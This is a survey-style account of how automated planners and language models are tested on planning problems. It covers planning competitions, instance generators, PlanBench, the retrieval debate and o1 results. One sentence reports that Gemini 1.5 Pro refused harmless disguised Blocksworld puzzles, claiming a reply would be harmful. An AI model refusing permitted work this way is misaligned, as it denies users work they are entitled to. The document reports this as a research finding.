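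Scorpion Maidu is also a portfolio, a program that divides its time among several planning methods or picks one to suit the instance. Portfolios do well because methods tend to fail on different domains. Taitler and colleagues report the objections that a portfolio of A and B that beats A alone can get credit for work that A mostly did, and that a portfolio's success is harder to learn from than a single method's. The organisers still allowed portfolios in 2023 because they could not find a definition that entrants couldn't work around. Entrants described 25 of the 65 classical entries as portfolios.

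### The Planner Museum

The competitions used different problems, computers and scoring rules, so their results do not show directly how much planners improved. Lequen and colleagues collected 29 successful planners from all ten competitions, repaired the older ones to run on a modern system, and tested them all on the same problems. Each planner had 30 minutes and 4 GiB of memory per instance. The 42 domains date from the competitions of 1998 to 2018. Many of the original instances were too easy for modern planners, so the researchers used rescaled instances from the Autoscale collection.

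For each competition, the table lists the planner that solved the most instances, provided that it solved more than every planner from earlier competitions.

| Planner | Year | Main method | Instances solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlackBox2 | 1998 | Graphplan and SAT | 42 |
| Fast Forward | 2000 | Relaxed plans | 537 |
| LAMA, first version | 2008 | Landmarks and relaxed plans | 644 |
| LAMA, second version | 2011 | The same, with improved search | 781 |
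| Mercury | 2014 | Partial delete relaxation | 819 |
| Saarplan | 2018 | Portfolio | 926 |
| Levitron | 2023 | Portfolio | 953 |

If every domain has 30 instances, as at least one does, there are 1,260 in total and Levitron solved about three-quarters of them. All the planners ran on the same type of processor, so the increase is due to better programs rather than faster computers.

The largest jump came between 1998 and 2000, though the 1998 figure is somewhat unfair to BlackBox2, which spends time looking for plans with the fewest steps and gets no credit for it here. None of the selected planners from 2002, 2004 or 2006 solved more instances than Fast Forward. After 2000, many researchers turned to problems with time and numerical quantities, which this comparison leaves out, so the field had not necessarily stalled. Lequen and colleagues also caution that some planners give up coverage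 for speed. DecStar, which won the agile track in 2023, solved 801 instances, fewer than Mercury.

Some old planners still beat all the recent ones in particular domains. In Scanalyzer, a domain from 2008, almost no planner solves more than 20 of the 30 instances, but System R, a planner from 2000 that tries to achieve one goal at a time, solves them all. SimPlanner, from 2002, has the best result in Satellite, solving roughly twice as many instances as recent planners.

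The later planners had an advantage that the study could not remove, because their developers could have used any of the 42 domains, whereas Fast Forward's developers had never seen most of them. The 2023 competition offers a rough check, because its seven classical domains were new to the competition and the organisers also ran LAMA on them. No entrant scored higher than LAMA in the agile track, and only three did in the satisficing track, where Levitron scored 71.8 and LAMA 68.8. That lead is about 4%, compared with 22% over LAMA's second version in the Planner Museum. The two figures measure different things, and seven domains are not many, but the difference suggests that part of the measured progress may be specific to familiar domains.

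### Keeping the test fair

The rescaling in the Planner Museum reflects a weakness of any fixed test set. Once most systems solve nearly all the problems, the scores no longer separate good systems from better ones. Generators can supply larger instances, but entrants may already know the domain, so the competitions also needed rules about what entrants could know in advance.

Under the International Planning Competition's 2008 rules, participants submitted their planners before seeing the domains. After that, they could change the planners only to fix bugs, and the organisers checked every change. *The first learning track of the international planning competition* (Fern, Khardon and Tadepalli, 2011) describes a similar rule for learning systems. Participants could not alter the code or adjust any settings once they had seen the training domains, but they still ran the training on their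 own machines. In 2023 the organisers ran the training, which, according to the competition website, would make fine-tuning impossible.

New domains can introduce difficulties that have little to do with planning. The 2023 Rubik's Cube domain relied on conditional effects, which occur only in certain circumstances. Half of the 22 competitors in the optimal track supported these poorly or not at all, which lowered their total scores. In Slitherlink, a logic puzzle, very few planners solved anything in the original PDDL version. They did much better on an automatic translation of the same puzzles that removed goals requiring a fact to be false. To avoid penalising planners for this, the organisers ran both versions and counted the better result.

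Scorpion Maidu and Levitron, the joint winners of the 2023 satisficing track, scored zero in the Labyrinth domain, a board game in which the maze changes as the player moves. An entry that finished near the bottom overall scored 14.1 in that domain.

Knowledge supplied by people is harder to control. The 2000 competition attracted 16 competitors, according to Hoffmann and Edelkamp (2005), and had a separate track for "hand-tailored" planners, whose developers could add advice about each domain. These planners performed extremely well, but nobody could tell how much of their success came from the planner and how much from the advice. After SHOP2, a planner by Dana Nau and colleagues, won the track in 2002, the planning researcher Subbarao Kambhampati joked, "Download SHOP2 here, download a Dana Nau here." The track soon fell out of favour.

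The SGPlan planners had undeclared domain-specific knowledge built in. SGPlan clearly won the satisficing track in 2004. In 2008, when the rules first required all entrants to publish their source code, Malte Helmert read SGPlan's code and found that it recognised particular competition domains and switched to special programs for them. Torralba and Croitoru paraphrase one of the checks as testing whether the domain's name starts with "d" and its last action has five arguments, and they say it is unclear which of SGPlan's authors was responsible. Lequen and colleagues also inspected the 2008 entry's code, confirmed that it relied on knowledge of specific domains, and left the whole SGPlan family out of their study.

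Renaming the domain would have defeated that check, and nobody would have needed to read the code. The 1998 organisers had disguised the names in one domain, Mystery, which is parcel delivery with limited fuel, but they did so to stop the planners' developers from working out what it was. Renaming would not have stopped a program that recognised domains by structure alone, for example by how many arguments each action has.

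## Generating test problems and setting their difficulty

A generator builds a planning instance from a few numbers, so whoever chooses the numbers sets the test's difficulty. Competition organisers used to choose them by hand, based on what planners could solve at the time. Researchers have since automated much of this work, and some programs now produce new rules as well as new instances.

### Sampling from size parameters

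A generator's parameters can control more than the number of objects. *Automatic Instance Generation for Classical Planning* (Torralba, Seipp and Sievers, 2021) gives the example of Nomystery, a domain in which a truck delivers packages with limited fuel. Its generator takes the number of locations, packages and roads, the most fuel that any road can use, and a number C called the constrainedness. The truck starts with C times the minimum fuel needed to solve the instance, so if C is 1, it can't waste any. Setting the fuel directly would be awkward, because extra fuel can make an instance easier while extra packages usually make it harder.

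PDDL cannot state which instances make sense. A Blocksworld domain file doesn't forbid a block that sits on itself, and a delivery domain file doesn't forbid a truck that is in two places at once. Müller, Rudolph and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Instance Generators in PDDL Planning*, explain that programmers have usually built these restrictions into the generator's code, where other researchers can easily miss them. The code can also contain accidental preferences that are easy to miss. For example, the Blocksworld generator from the 2023 competition tends to produce instances with few towers, so a planner could do well on them and still be weak on instances with many short towers.

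### Working backward from the goal

Random sampling can produce unsolvable instances. A random Sokoban level, for example, may well contain a box that can never reach a storage square. Blocksworld doesn't have this problem, because the hand can turn any arrangement into any other. Taylor and Parberry published a Sokoban generator in 2011 that avoids it. As the developer Yurukusa describes the method in *I Built a Procedural Sokoban Generator in One Day*, it starts with every box on a storage square and applies legal pushes in reverse.

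A reversed push is a pull, in which the worker steps back and the box follows. Suppose a corridor has five squares, with the storage square at the right-hand end. In the solved position, the box is on square 5 and the worker is on square 4. After two pulls, the box is on square 3 and the worker is on square 2. The level starts from this position, and the player solves it by pushing right twice. Each pull can be undone by a push, so the level has a solution if the program applies the rules correctly. Yurukusa's own version repeatedly produced unsolvable levels, so the output is still worth checking.

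A Sokoban puzzle made by pulling boxes a hundred times from the goal may take fewer than a hundred pushes to solve. The generator has to search to find a position's true distance from the goal, and the number of positions grows exponentially with the number of boxes. Taylor and Parberry report on their web page, *Sokoban Generator*, that their program takes exponential time but is fast enough to prepare levels about as large and complex as the human-designed ones available online. In *Procedural Generation of Initial States of Sokoban*, Bento, Pereira and Lelis (2019) steered the search towards difficult positions, using difficulty estimates calculated from simplified versions of the puzzle. Their system generated solvable positions that were harder for a Sokoban solver than human-designed ones.

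Generators can also supply enough levels to train a neural network. In *An investigation of Model-free planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2018) released Boxoban, a collection of Sokoban-like levels with four boxes and four targets each. The unfiltered set in DeepMind's *Boxoban Sokoban levels* has 900,000 levels for training and 1,000 for testing.

### Tuning difficulty against planners

Torralba, Seipp and Sievers built a tool called Autoscale to choose the parameters automatically. Lequen and colleagues used instances rescaled by Autoscale to compare 28 years of planners.

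Autoscale tries to make difficulty rise smoothly, because coverage can otherwise hide large differences between planners. Suppose planner B is always twice as fast as planner A, each instance takes three times as long as the one before, and the time limit is 300 seconds. If A solves its last instance in 250 seconds, the next would take A 750 seconds and B 375, so neither solves it and both get the same coverage. If run times only doubled, B would solve the next instance in 250 seconds and A would fail. Autoscale therefore looks for series in which run times grow by a factor of 1.5 to 2.

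For each setting of the parameters, Autoscale generates three instances and runs several planners on them for up to three minutes. It uses only the fastest planner's time on each instance, so that adding several similar planners doesn't bias the test towards their strengths. Then it selects 30 settings, ranging from instances that a basic planner solves within 30 seconds to ones that no current planner should be able to solve. One series for Nomystery starts with 5 locations and 9 packages, then 6 and 10, 7 and 11, 8 and 13, with C fixed at 1.5. Autoscale chooses settings rather than particular instances, and the final test set uses new random seeds, so it can't pick unusual instances that happen to suit the planners it used.

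Torralba and colleagues tuned the settings with planners available in 2014 and tested the result on planners from 2018. Of the 85 original competition instances in the domains Grid, Driverlog, Rovers and Snake, Dual-BFWS solved 80, OLCFF 77 and LAMA 70. Of 120 Autoscale instances from the same domains, OLCFF solved 85, LAMA 68 and Dual-BFWS 66. Dual-BFWS dropped from first to last mainly because the original instances in three of the domains were too easy to distinguish the three planners.

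Autoscale measures difficulty for classical planners. The twentieth instance might be no harder for a language model than the tenth, or the model might fail on both because the description is long. Using these instances to grade language models therefore requires a separate check that the difficulty scale also holds for these models.

### Generating the generators and the rules

Writing a generator for each new domain takes time. In *Domain-Independent Instance Generation for Classical Planning*, Grundke, Helmert and Röger (2025) start from a formal description of which instances are legal and use a logic solver to find instances that satisfy it. This method works for any domain with such a description but is slow on large instances.

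Müller and colleagues instead had a language model write the generator. A test program runs the generator, checks the instances and sends any errors back to the model, which tries again. The program also reports how varied the instances are, because a generator could avoid errors by returning the same legal instance every time. They mainly used GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, and each generator took ten minutes. They then tried to match the sizes of the medium test instances, which average 236 objects, in nine domains from the 2023 learning competition. Their generators produced all the matching instances in two minutes, while the logic-solver method took 43 hours to produce about a third. Their solvability test ignores delete effects, so an unsolvable instance with too little fuel could pass it.

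All these methods keep the rules of the domain fixed. Another approach is to change the rules themselves. PuzzleJAX, which Earle and colleagues built, runs games written in PuzzleScript, a language for grid puzzles in which a single line defines how Sokoban works:

```
[ > Player | Crate ] -> [ > Player | > Crate ]
```

If the player moves towards an adjacent crate, the crate moves in the same direction. Adding another rule that removes any three crates in a line creates a different game. PuzzleJAX includes more than 2,500 games and can also run new sets of rules.

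However, the experiments used games that people had already published online, so a language model may have read about them. The models did poorly even on a game that involves pushing and pulling letters to spell "cat" or "act". Earle and colleagues suggest several reasons besides the unfamiliar rules: the models had no memory of their previous actions, nowhere to keep notes and no way to undo a move. They also say the results need updating with more recent models.

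Schwartz and Boockmann's programs generate whole PDDL domains. Bylander found that many random planning problems are either unsolvable or easy, so a tester who uses random rules may have to discard most of the resulting problems.

### Practical planning tasks

PDDL puzzles leave out much of what people mean by planning, such as drawing up a staff rota or distributing emergency supplies. *PlanningBench* (Zhao, Xu et al., 2026) generates tasks of this kind in ordinary language. Twenty annotators worked with researchers to break down real examples into more than 30 types of task and a set of constraints for each. The generator picks a type of task and combines one to three basic constraints (such as a capacity limit) with up to two of medium difficulty (such as fairness) and at most one hard one (such as conflicting objectives).

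One language model writes the problem and a checklist, a second attempts the problem, and a third checks the attempt. If the attempt succeeds, the first model writes another version with more of the harder constraints. People then review and correct the tasks. In a sample they audited, about 14% of the tasks needed more than minor revision.

The final test has 467 tasks. GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting did best, satisfying 92% of the checklist items on average but every item on only 63% of the tasks. It satisfied every item on 63% of tasks with two to six items and 40% of those with 15 or more. Complete success could decline this way even if the model had no trouble combining constraints. If it satisfied each item independently with a probability of 92%, it would complete about 61% of six-item tasks and 29% of fifteen-item ones.

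Zhao and colleagues used a language model, GPT-oss-120b, to mark the answers, and it can make mistakes that a PDDL validator would not. The same model had checked the attempts during task generation, so its errors could affect both the selection of hard tasks and the final scores.

### What a generator can vary

Difficulty has several sources, and a generator can often change them separately.

| Feature | Example of a change | Effect on the problem |
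|---|---|---|
| Plan length | Add a disk to the Tower of Hanoi | More steps to complete without a mistake, though each choice may be as easy as before |
| Branching, the number of legal actions at each step | Let the player change any square on a grid instead of moving one piece | Search grows quickly: ten steps with two choices each give 1,024 sequences, while ten choices each give 10 billion |
| Interacting goals | Make several deliveries share one supply of fuel | Achieving one goal can make another harder, so the order matters |
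| Dead ends | Put boxes near walls, or reduce the spare fuel | The agent may be unable to recover from a mistake |
| Irrelevant objects | Add trucks and towns that no delivery needs | The shortest plan stays the same, but there is more to read and there are more useless actions |
| Names | Replace "truck" with an arbitrary string | The structure stays the same, but the words no longer give any clues |

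Many familiar puzzles combine several sources of difficulty. *Improved Heuristic and Tie-Breaking for Optimally Solving Sokoban* (Pereira et al., 2016) describes Sokoban as having many possible moves, long solutions and unsolvable positions. A failure in Sokoban therefore doesn't show which of the three caused it. Similarly, adding a block to a Blocksworld instance usually makes the plan longer and also increases the number of legal actions.

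Müller and colleagues separated two of these features, the number of objects and the length of the plan, in Transport, a domain about delivering packages by road. They generated instances with between 10 and 100 objects and gave them to GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano at a low reasoning setting. On ordinary instances, both models' success rates quickly fell to nearly zero as the number of objects grew. The researchers then restricted the generator to instances with a single package to deliver, a truck already beside it and a destination one or two roads away. Three or four actions are enough to solve any of these, however many other objects there are. GPT-5.4 mini solved more than 75% of them, while GPT-5.4 nano consistently solved fewer than half.

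The larger model could therefore usually handle a long description if the plan was short, so length was probably not the main reason it failed on the ordinary instances. The smaller model had trouble even with plans of three or four actions. It may have struggled to find the relevant facts among the irrelevant ones, although the results don't rule out other explanations.

### Which measure predicts difficulty?

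Researchers often use the number of objects as a measure of difficulty because it is easy to count. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, compared it with several alternatives. They generated 200 instances in each of seven domains and found the length of each instance's shortest plan with breadth-first search, which tries all shorter plans before longer ones. They then used rank correlation to test how well each measure ordered the instances by plan length, where 1 means the order is exactly right and 0 means there is no relationship.

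They reserved three domains for the test: Blocksworld, Logistics and Mystery Blocksworld, which has the rules of Blocksworld but arbitrary names.

| Measure | Blocksworld | Logistics | Mystery Blocksworld | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive heuristic | 0.894 | 0.976 | 0.923 | 0.931 |
| Number of unsatisfied goals | 0.764 | 0.969 | 0.673 | 0.802 |
| Linear model of 28 simple features | 0.644 | 0.889 | 0.587 | 0.707 |
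| Number of objects | 0.764 | 0.544 | 0.662 | 0.657 |
| ARC, a trained retrieval model | 0.294 | 0.652 | 0.254 | 0.400 |

The additive heuristic, which estimates plan length by ignoring delete effects, did best without any training. This study's version differs slightly from HSP's because it adds up the number of layers needed to reach each goal in the relaxed problem, so actions that could happen in parallel don't count separately.

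Debnath and colleagues designed a neural network, ARC, that estimates an instance's difficulty by comparing it with 60 labelled examples from another domain. ARC did not meet the criterion they had set before training for improvement over the simpler measures, and its results varied widely between training runs. A general-purpose language model, Qwen 2.5-72B, did much better when they showed it 20 labelled examples and asked for a difficulty score from 0 to 100. Its mean correlation was 0.826, on a smaller sample of instances.

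These results apply only to short plans. The search stopped at a depth of 12 actions or after 5,000 nodes, and the researchers excluded every instance it had not solved. This removed 37% of the Blocksworld instances, 18% of the Logistics instances and a third of the Mystery Blocksworld instances, and the hardest instances were the most likely to be excluded. The median Blocksworld plan had only four actions. The additive heuristic estimates plan length, so it is not very surprising that it works well in this range. It could do worse on plans with hundreds of actions, because it doesn't account for interactions and longer plans have more of them.

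Plan length also differs from the amount of search, so the number of objects can be a good guide to search effort even when it is a poor guide to plan length. In a further test on 60 instances from each of the two Blocksworld versions, Debnath and colleagues counted how many states a separate heuristic search program explored. The number of objects had a correlation of 0.916 with this count in Blocksworld and 0.790 in Mystery Blocksworld, compared with 0.683 and 0.502 for the linear model. The comparison did not include the additive heuristic.

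Neither measure accounts for the names of predicates and actions, which can greatly affect a language model's performance. Debnath and colleagues gave Qwen 2.5-72B the same 40 Blocksworld instances five times, replacing more of these names with meaningless ones each time. The shortest plans stayed the same.

| Names replaced | Valid plans |
|---|---|
| None | 67.5% |
| 25% | 62.5% |
| 50% | 47.5% |
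| 75% | 37.5% |
| All | 40.0% |

The number of valid plans fell from 27 to 16, though with only 40 instances, the exact size of the effect is uncertain. The model never declined to answer, and its additional failures came from badly written or illegal actions. In a separate run with 40 instances from each domain, the same model solved 30% in ordinary Blocksworld and 35% in Mystery Blocksworld. This comparison is weaker than the renaming experiment because it used different instances, but it suggests that the effect may vary between sets. The model could output at most 2,048 tokens, far fewer than recent reasoning models typically use.

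A benchmark that reports only the number of objects would be more informative if it also reported plan length and search effort, and tested the same instances under different names.

### New instances of a familiar family

The main objection to generated tests is that a new instance may still belong to a family the model was trained on, so a method specific to that family may be enough to solve it. A network trained on Boxoban's 900,000 levels can be tested on 1,000 new ones, but every level in both sets has four boxes and four targets. A good score would show that the network can solve Boxoban levels, but it would be much weaker evidence that it can plan in general.

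Generators make this problem worse because the same program can produce both the test and the training data. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training reinforces whatever led to correct answers. Generated planning problems suit this well because a generator can produce as many as needed and a program can mark every attempt. Many of the standard PDDL generators are public, so a tester often can't know whether a developer has used them for training.

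Zhao and colleagues trained a language model with about 30 billion parameters on 300 PlanningBench tasks. Its rate of complete success rose from 29% to 47% on TravelPlanner, a separate trip-planning benchmark, and from 51% to 58% on ChinaTravel. Training on a similar number of human-written tasks raised the two rates to only 34% and 52%.

These gains could mean that the model became better at planning in general, or that it had practised something close to the test. Routing and travel is one of the six groups of tasks in PlanningBench, so the travel benchmarks were partly familiar. However, the model's score also rose from 38% to 53% on Collie, a test of following complicated writing instructions, which suggests that it had learned something broader about satisfying many requirements at once. A higher planning score after this kind of training may therefore reflect real improvement, but the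 score alone doesn't show how far that improvement extends.

The usual reply is to test on families that were not in the training data, preferably with new rules. The study by Debnath and colleagues offers some indirect evidence that this matters, and that changing the names is not enough. In their main experiment, they trained the linear model on Depot, Rovers and Satellite, none of which has the same rules as Blocksworld, although Depot also involves stacking. They also trained it on every domain except the one being tested. When they left out Blocksworld, the training data still included Mystery Blocksworld, which has the same rules under different names, and the correlation rose from 0.644 to 0.873. When they left out Mystery Blocksworld, it rose from 0.587 to 0.881. In Logistics, which had no counterpart with the same rules, it rose only from 0.889 to 0.917. The shared rules may not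 explain the whole difference, because the model had more training domains in every case and Logistics had less room for improvement. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if a domain with the same structure had leaked into the training data under another name.

Müller and colleagues found a clearer failure within a single domain, Satellite, which involves pointing satellites and taking images. They tested a program that a language model had written to solve any instance of the domain. It solved 80% to 100% of ordinary instances, but its success rate dropped sharply when every satellite started with an instrument already switched on. The program had a bug that went unnoticed because the instances used to develop it had not included that situation. A neural network trained for the same domain still solved nearly all of the modified instances, so the change had not simply made the problems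 harder.

None of these experiments measures how much practice with familiar families raises the scores of leading language models. To do that, researchers would need to control the training data and compare scores on families of similar difficulty, only some of which the model had practised. Without access to the training data, a tester can at least write new rules and check that they aren't equivalent to those of an existing domain. The tester should also keep the rules private until the test is over, because developers can use published rules to generate as much training data as they like.

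## Language models on planning tests, 2022 to 2024

In the summer of 2022, Subbarao Kambhampati's research group at Arizona State University began giving planning problems to GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. Kambhampati (2024) recalls in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* that most claims about such models' reasoning were still anecdotal then. Over the next two years, the group tested each new generation of models and found that the models failed on many problems that most people could solve. Kambhampati concluded that language models do not plan. In September 2024, OpenAI released an early version of o1, which solved nearly all of the group's standard problems.

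### PlanBench and Mystery Blocksworld

PlanBench, the group's benchmark, contains about 26,250 prompts based on two competition domains, Blocksworld and Logistics. In Logistics, trucks carry packages within cities and aeroplanes carry them between cities. Its best-known part is a set of 600 small Blocksworld instances from a competition generator. Each instance has three to five blocks and a plan of 2 to 16 actions.

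Each prompt gives the rules in English, the starting position and the goal. One-shot prompts, unlike zero-shot prompts, also include a solved example. A program converts the model's answer into PDDL, and the validator VAL checks it.

Finding a plan is only one of the eight tasks in PlanBench. Valmeekam and colleagues tested GPT-4 and InstructGPT-3, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, on all eight.

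| Blocksworld task | InstructGPT-3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Find a plan | 7% | 34% |
| Find a cheapest plan | 6% | 33% |
| Judge whether a given plan works and, if not, explain why | 12% | 59% |
| State which facts hold after a given sequence of actions | 1% | 32% |
| Make a new plan after an unexpected change | 7% | 48% |
| Extend the pattern in an example plan to a new problem | 10% | 28% |
| Reuse the beginning of an example plan | 17% | 65% |
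| Solve the example problem again with its goals in a different order | 78% | 77% |

In the last task, the prompt contains a correct plan for the same problem, so the model only has to copy it. The weaker model matched GPT-4 on this task. The fourth task involves no search, but GPT-4 was wrong about two-thirds of the time. Many of its bad plans may therefore have come from losing track of the blocks rather than from choosing the wrong actions.

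*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) analysed models' answers to the eight tasks of a later benchmark, ACPBench Hard, and found evidence of two distinct planning abilities, so the tasks may not all measure the same skill.

For Mystery Blocksworld, the group took the 600 problems and replaced the words for actions and conditions with misleading ones. Picking up a block becomes "attack", unstacking becomes "feast", and a block on top of another "craves" it. "Attack" requires "province", "planet" and "harmony", which stand for the block being clear, the block being on the table and the hand being empty. Another version uses random strings instead.

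The next table shows how many of the 600 problems each model solved, using the better of its one-shot and zero-shot scores (GPT-3 has only a one-shot score). The first three rows come from *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023), and the rest from *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024).

| Model | Released | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
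|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 6 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 37 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 210 | 26 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2024 | 356 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 213 | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | 346 | 19 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 376 | 21 |

The best score on ordinary Blocksworld rose from 1% to almost 63%, while no model reached 5% on the disguised problems. For comparison, the group gave 50 people one ordinary instance each, and 39 of them (78%) found a valid plan. The participants did not attempt the disguised version, so the study doesn't show how much the misleading words would hinder people.

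Besides removing helpful clues, the misleading words in the Mystery prompts led Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to refuse to answer, on the grounds that a reply would be harmful. Random strings avoid that problem, but GPT-4 did no better with them, solving 12 of the 600 problems when given an example and none without one.

The group also gave GPT-4 a complete key for translating the misleading words back into blocks and a table, and suggested that it use those terms. GPT-4 solved only 10% of the problems. A model that could reliably translate the words should have solved about 35%, as GPT-4 did in ordinary Blocksworld. Language models were generally good at translating between formats, so GPT-4 seems to have had trouble combining translation with planning, though it could do each separately.

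### The argument that language models retrieve

Kambhampati's explanation was that language models perform "universal approximate retrieval". Unlike a database, which returns a stored record exactly, a language model reconstructs a likely continuation one word at a time, so it can combine pieces of many texts into something new but may get even a familiar answer wrong. On this view, GPT-4 did better than GPT-3 because it was better at retrieval, and it failed on Mystery Blocksworld because the new names made retrieval less effective.

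He illustrates the difficulty of telling planning from retrieval with the interview question "Why are manhole covers round?" The question may once have tested a candidate's reasoning, but now it mostly shows whether the candidate has practised with lists of interview questions.

Kambhampati argued that the many papers reporting that language models could plan often confused general knowledge about planning with a plan that someone could carry out. A model can write a sensible list of steps for a wedding, but nobody checks whether each step will be possible when its turn comes. In other studies, a person pointed out the model's mistakes until it gave a correct answer. Kambhampati compared this with Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended signals from people who knew the answer.

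Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on 1,000 other Blocksworld instances and their plans. This raised the number of test instances it solved from six to 122 out of 600, an effect they described as limited. Bohnet, Nova and colleagues were more positive in *Exploring and Benchmarking Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2024). They reported that training on optimal plans improved models' planning, and they also had some success with putting many solved examples in the prompt.

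Kambhampati had already argued that such gains would not show an ability to plan, because training on solved problems only turns planning into retrieval. This argument makes his hypothesis hard to refute, since only success on problems unlike the training data would count as evidence against it. Disguised and enlarged problems therefore became central to the debate.

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues also made a theoretical argument in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024). They point out that a language model takes constant time to produce each token, however hard the question is. They say such a system cannot be doing "principled reasoning on its own", since hard problems need more computation than easy ones.

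This is a good argument about single-token answers. But a model that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before its answer does roughly 1,000 times as much computation, and it can write more for harder problems. Kambhampati and colleagues mention step-by-step prompts and training in a footnote, and reply that these change the nature of the original prompt or training. They also had experimental reasons to doubt that written steps helped much.

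Kambhampati joked that people could stop a rogue GPT-4 by giving it a simple planning problem. But he and his colleagues were worried about the rush to build agents from language models, because a system that acts without being able to plan is likely to cause unpleasant results.

### Learning from worked examples

In chain-of-thought prompting, the user asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, often after showing it worked examples. If the model learns a method from the examples, it should apply that method to larger problems. *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested this on a very easy type of Blocksworld problem. Every block starts on the table and the goal is a single tower, so the model only has to read the order from the goal and stack the blocks. The examples showed towers of 2 and 3 blocks, and the test towers had 3 to 20.

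GPT-4 solved 4% of 261 such problems without examples and 59% after seeing worked examples of exactly this type. Its accuracy fell sharply as the towers grew taller, although the method is the same for any height. Examples that explained why each action was legal, in a format usable for any PDDL domain, raised its score only to 7%.

The results from Stechly and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that worked examples must closely resemble the problem to help. Examples of the general Blocksworld method (unstack everything, then rebuild) raised GPT-4's score to 51%, not far below the 59% it reached with specialised examples. Claude 3 Opus did better with the general method (37%) than with the specialised one (24.5%). The failure on taller towers is stronger evidence, since it occurred with every prompt they tried.

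*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* treats this brittleness as a weakness of standard models, but the prompting method may also contribute. *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025) argues that chain-of-thought examples encourage a single line of reasoning, whereas planning often requires a model to explore several paths and backtrack when one fails.

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri and colleagues, 2023) had earlier found similar limits outside planning. It examined compositionality, the ability to solve a large problem by combining solutions to its parts. According to Stechly and colleagues, the study found that models failed to generalise in multiplication, puzzles and a number-sequence problem, even after training on worked solutions. Dziri and colleagues argued that the models match parts of a problem to familiar patterns and have some chance of error at each step. If a model gets each step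 right with probability p, and errors are independent, it completes n steps correctly with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.98, that is 82% for 10 steps and 13% for 100.

Stechly and colleagues used arithmetic to test whether accumulating errors explained models' failures on long problems. Under their rules, there are 118 calculations with two single-digit numbers and a single-digit result, and all five models they tested got every one right. GPT-4 Turbo still failed on long expressions made up of these calculations. Stechly and colleagues concluded that accumulating errors were not the cause, and that the model had failed to learn the method from the examples it was given.

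The test makes calculation errors an unlikely cause. However, the model also has to find the right pair of brackets and copy the rest of the expression at every step, and errors in those operations could still accumulate. Researchers returned to this question in 2025, in a dispute about long puzzles.

### Self-criticism and LLM-Modulo

Kambhampati's group doubted that a model that can't reliably find a plan could do better by recognising its bad plans and trying again. Checking a plan is usually computationally easier than finding one, but they argued that if a model retrieves its answers, there is no reason to expect it to be better at the easier task.

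Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 solve planning problems, graph colouring problems (giving connected points in a network different colours) and the Game of 24 (combining four numbers to make 24), then criticise and revise its answers for up to 15 rounds. Self-criticism made the results worse in almost every domain. GPT-4 often rejected correct answers and then gave wrong ones.

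The results improved substantially when a reliable program, such as VAL for the planning problems, checked the answers. The amount of detail in the program's feedback often made no difference. Most of the improvement came from asking GPT-4 the same question again, without feedback, until the program accepted an answer. GPT-4 therefore seems to have benefited mainly from repeated attempts and reliable checking, and much less from feedback on its errors.

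Kambhampati and colleagues proposed a general design along these lines, called LLM-Modulo. A language model suggests a plan, and external critics check different aspects of it. If a critic finds a fault, the system adds the criticism to the prompt and the model tries again. The system returns only plans that pass, so every plan it returns is valid as long as the critics are correct. It may return no plan, because the model may never suggest a valid one.

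In this design, the model can also help a user fill in missing details of a request, convert plans into a format the critics can parse, or draft a domain description for people to correct. Someone still has to provide the critics, which is easy for a PDDL domain and much harder for an everyday task such as planning a wedding.

Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues tested a simple version in 2023 with VAL as the only critic. In each of three domains, they took 50 instances that GPT-4 had failed and allowed up to 15 rounds of feedback. GPT-4 then solved 82% of them in Blocksworld and 70% in Logistics, averaging fewer than four rounds per success. In Mystery Blocksworld it solved only 10%.

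GPT-4's plans also served as starting points for LPG, a classical planner that repairs flawed plans. In Blocksworld, LPG needed an average of 8.9 search steps with GPT-4's plan and 15.8 with an empty one. In Mystery Blocksworld, it needed 16.1 steps with GPT-4's plan, slightly more than with an empty one. GPT-4's plans therefore reduced LPG's search, on average, only when the names were familiar.

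### OpenAI's o1

OpenAI released o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini in September 2024. Both produce a long hidden chain of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI did not publish the details, but Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati guessed that it had used reinforcement learning to teach the models which reasoning steps were useful. They published their first results about a week after the release.

Without an example in the prompt, o1-preview solved 97.8% of the 600 Blocksworld problems. The best earlier model, Llama 3.1 405B, had solved 62.6%. On the disguised problems of Mystery Blocksworld, o1-preview solved 52.8%. In case the model had seen that disguise during training, the researchers made a new one from random strings, and o1-preview solved 37.3% of those problems. These results were the first substantial progress on disguised problems, and retrieval of similar text does not easily explain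 them. However, o1-preview still solved far fewer problems when they were disguised, while the classical planner Fast Downward solved every problem in all three versions.

The o1-preview model did much worse on longer problems. It solved 23.6% of 110 undisguised Blocksworld instances with 6 to 20 blocks, whose shortest plans had 20 to 40 actions. Most of its successes had plans of fewer than 28 actions. The amount of reasoning it produced levelled off on harder problems, so this early version may have had a limit that lowered its scores.

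Sometimes the correct answer is that no plan exists. A security analyst, for example, may want to confirm that an attacker cannot get into a network. To test whether the model could recognize unsolvable problems, the researchers added an impossible condition to the goals of 100 instances, such as requiring c to be on d while d is on c. The model correctly identified 27% as unsolvable, returned an empty plan without explanation for 19%, and gave a full plan for the other 54%.

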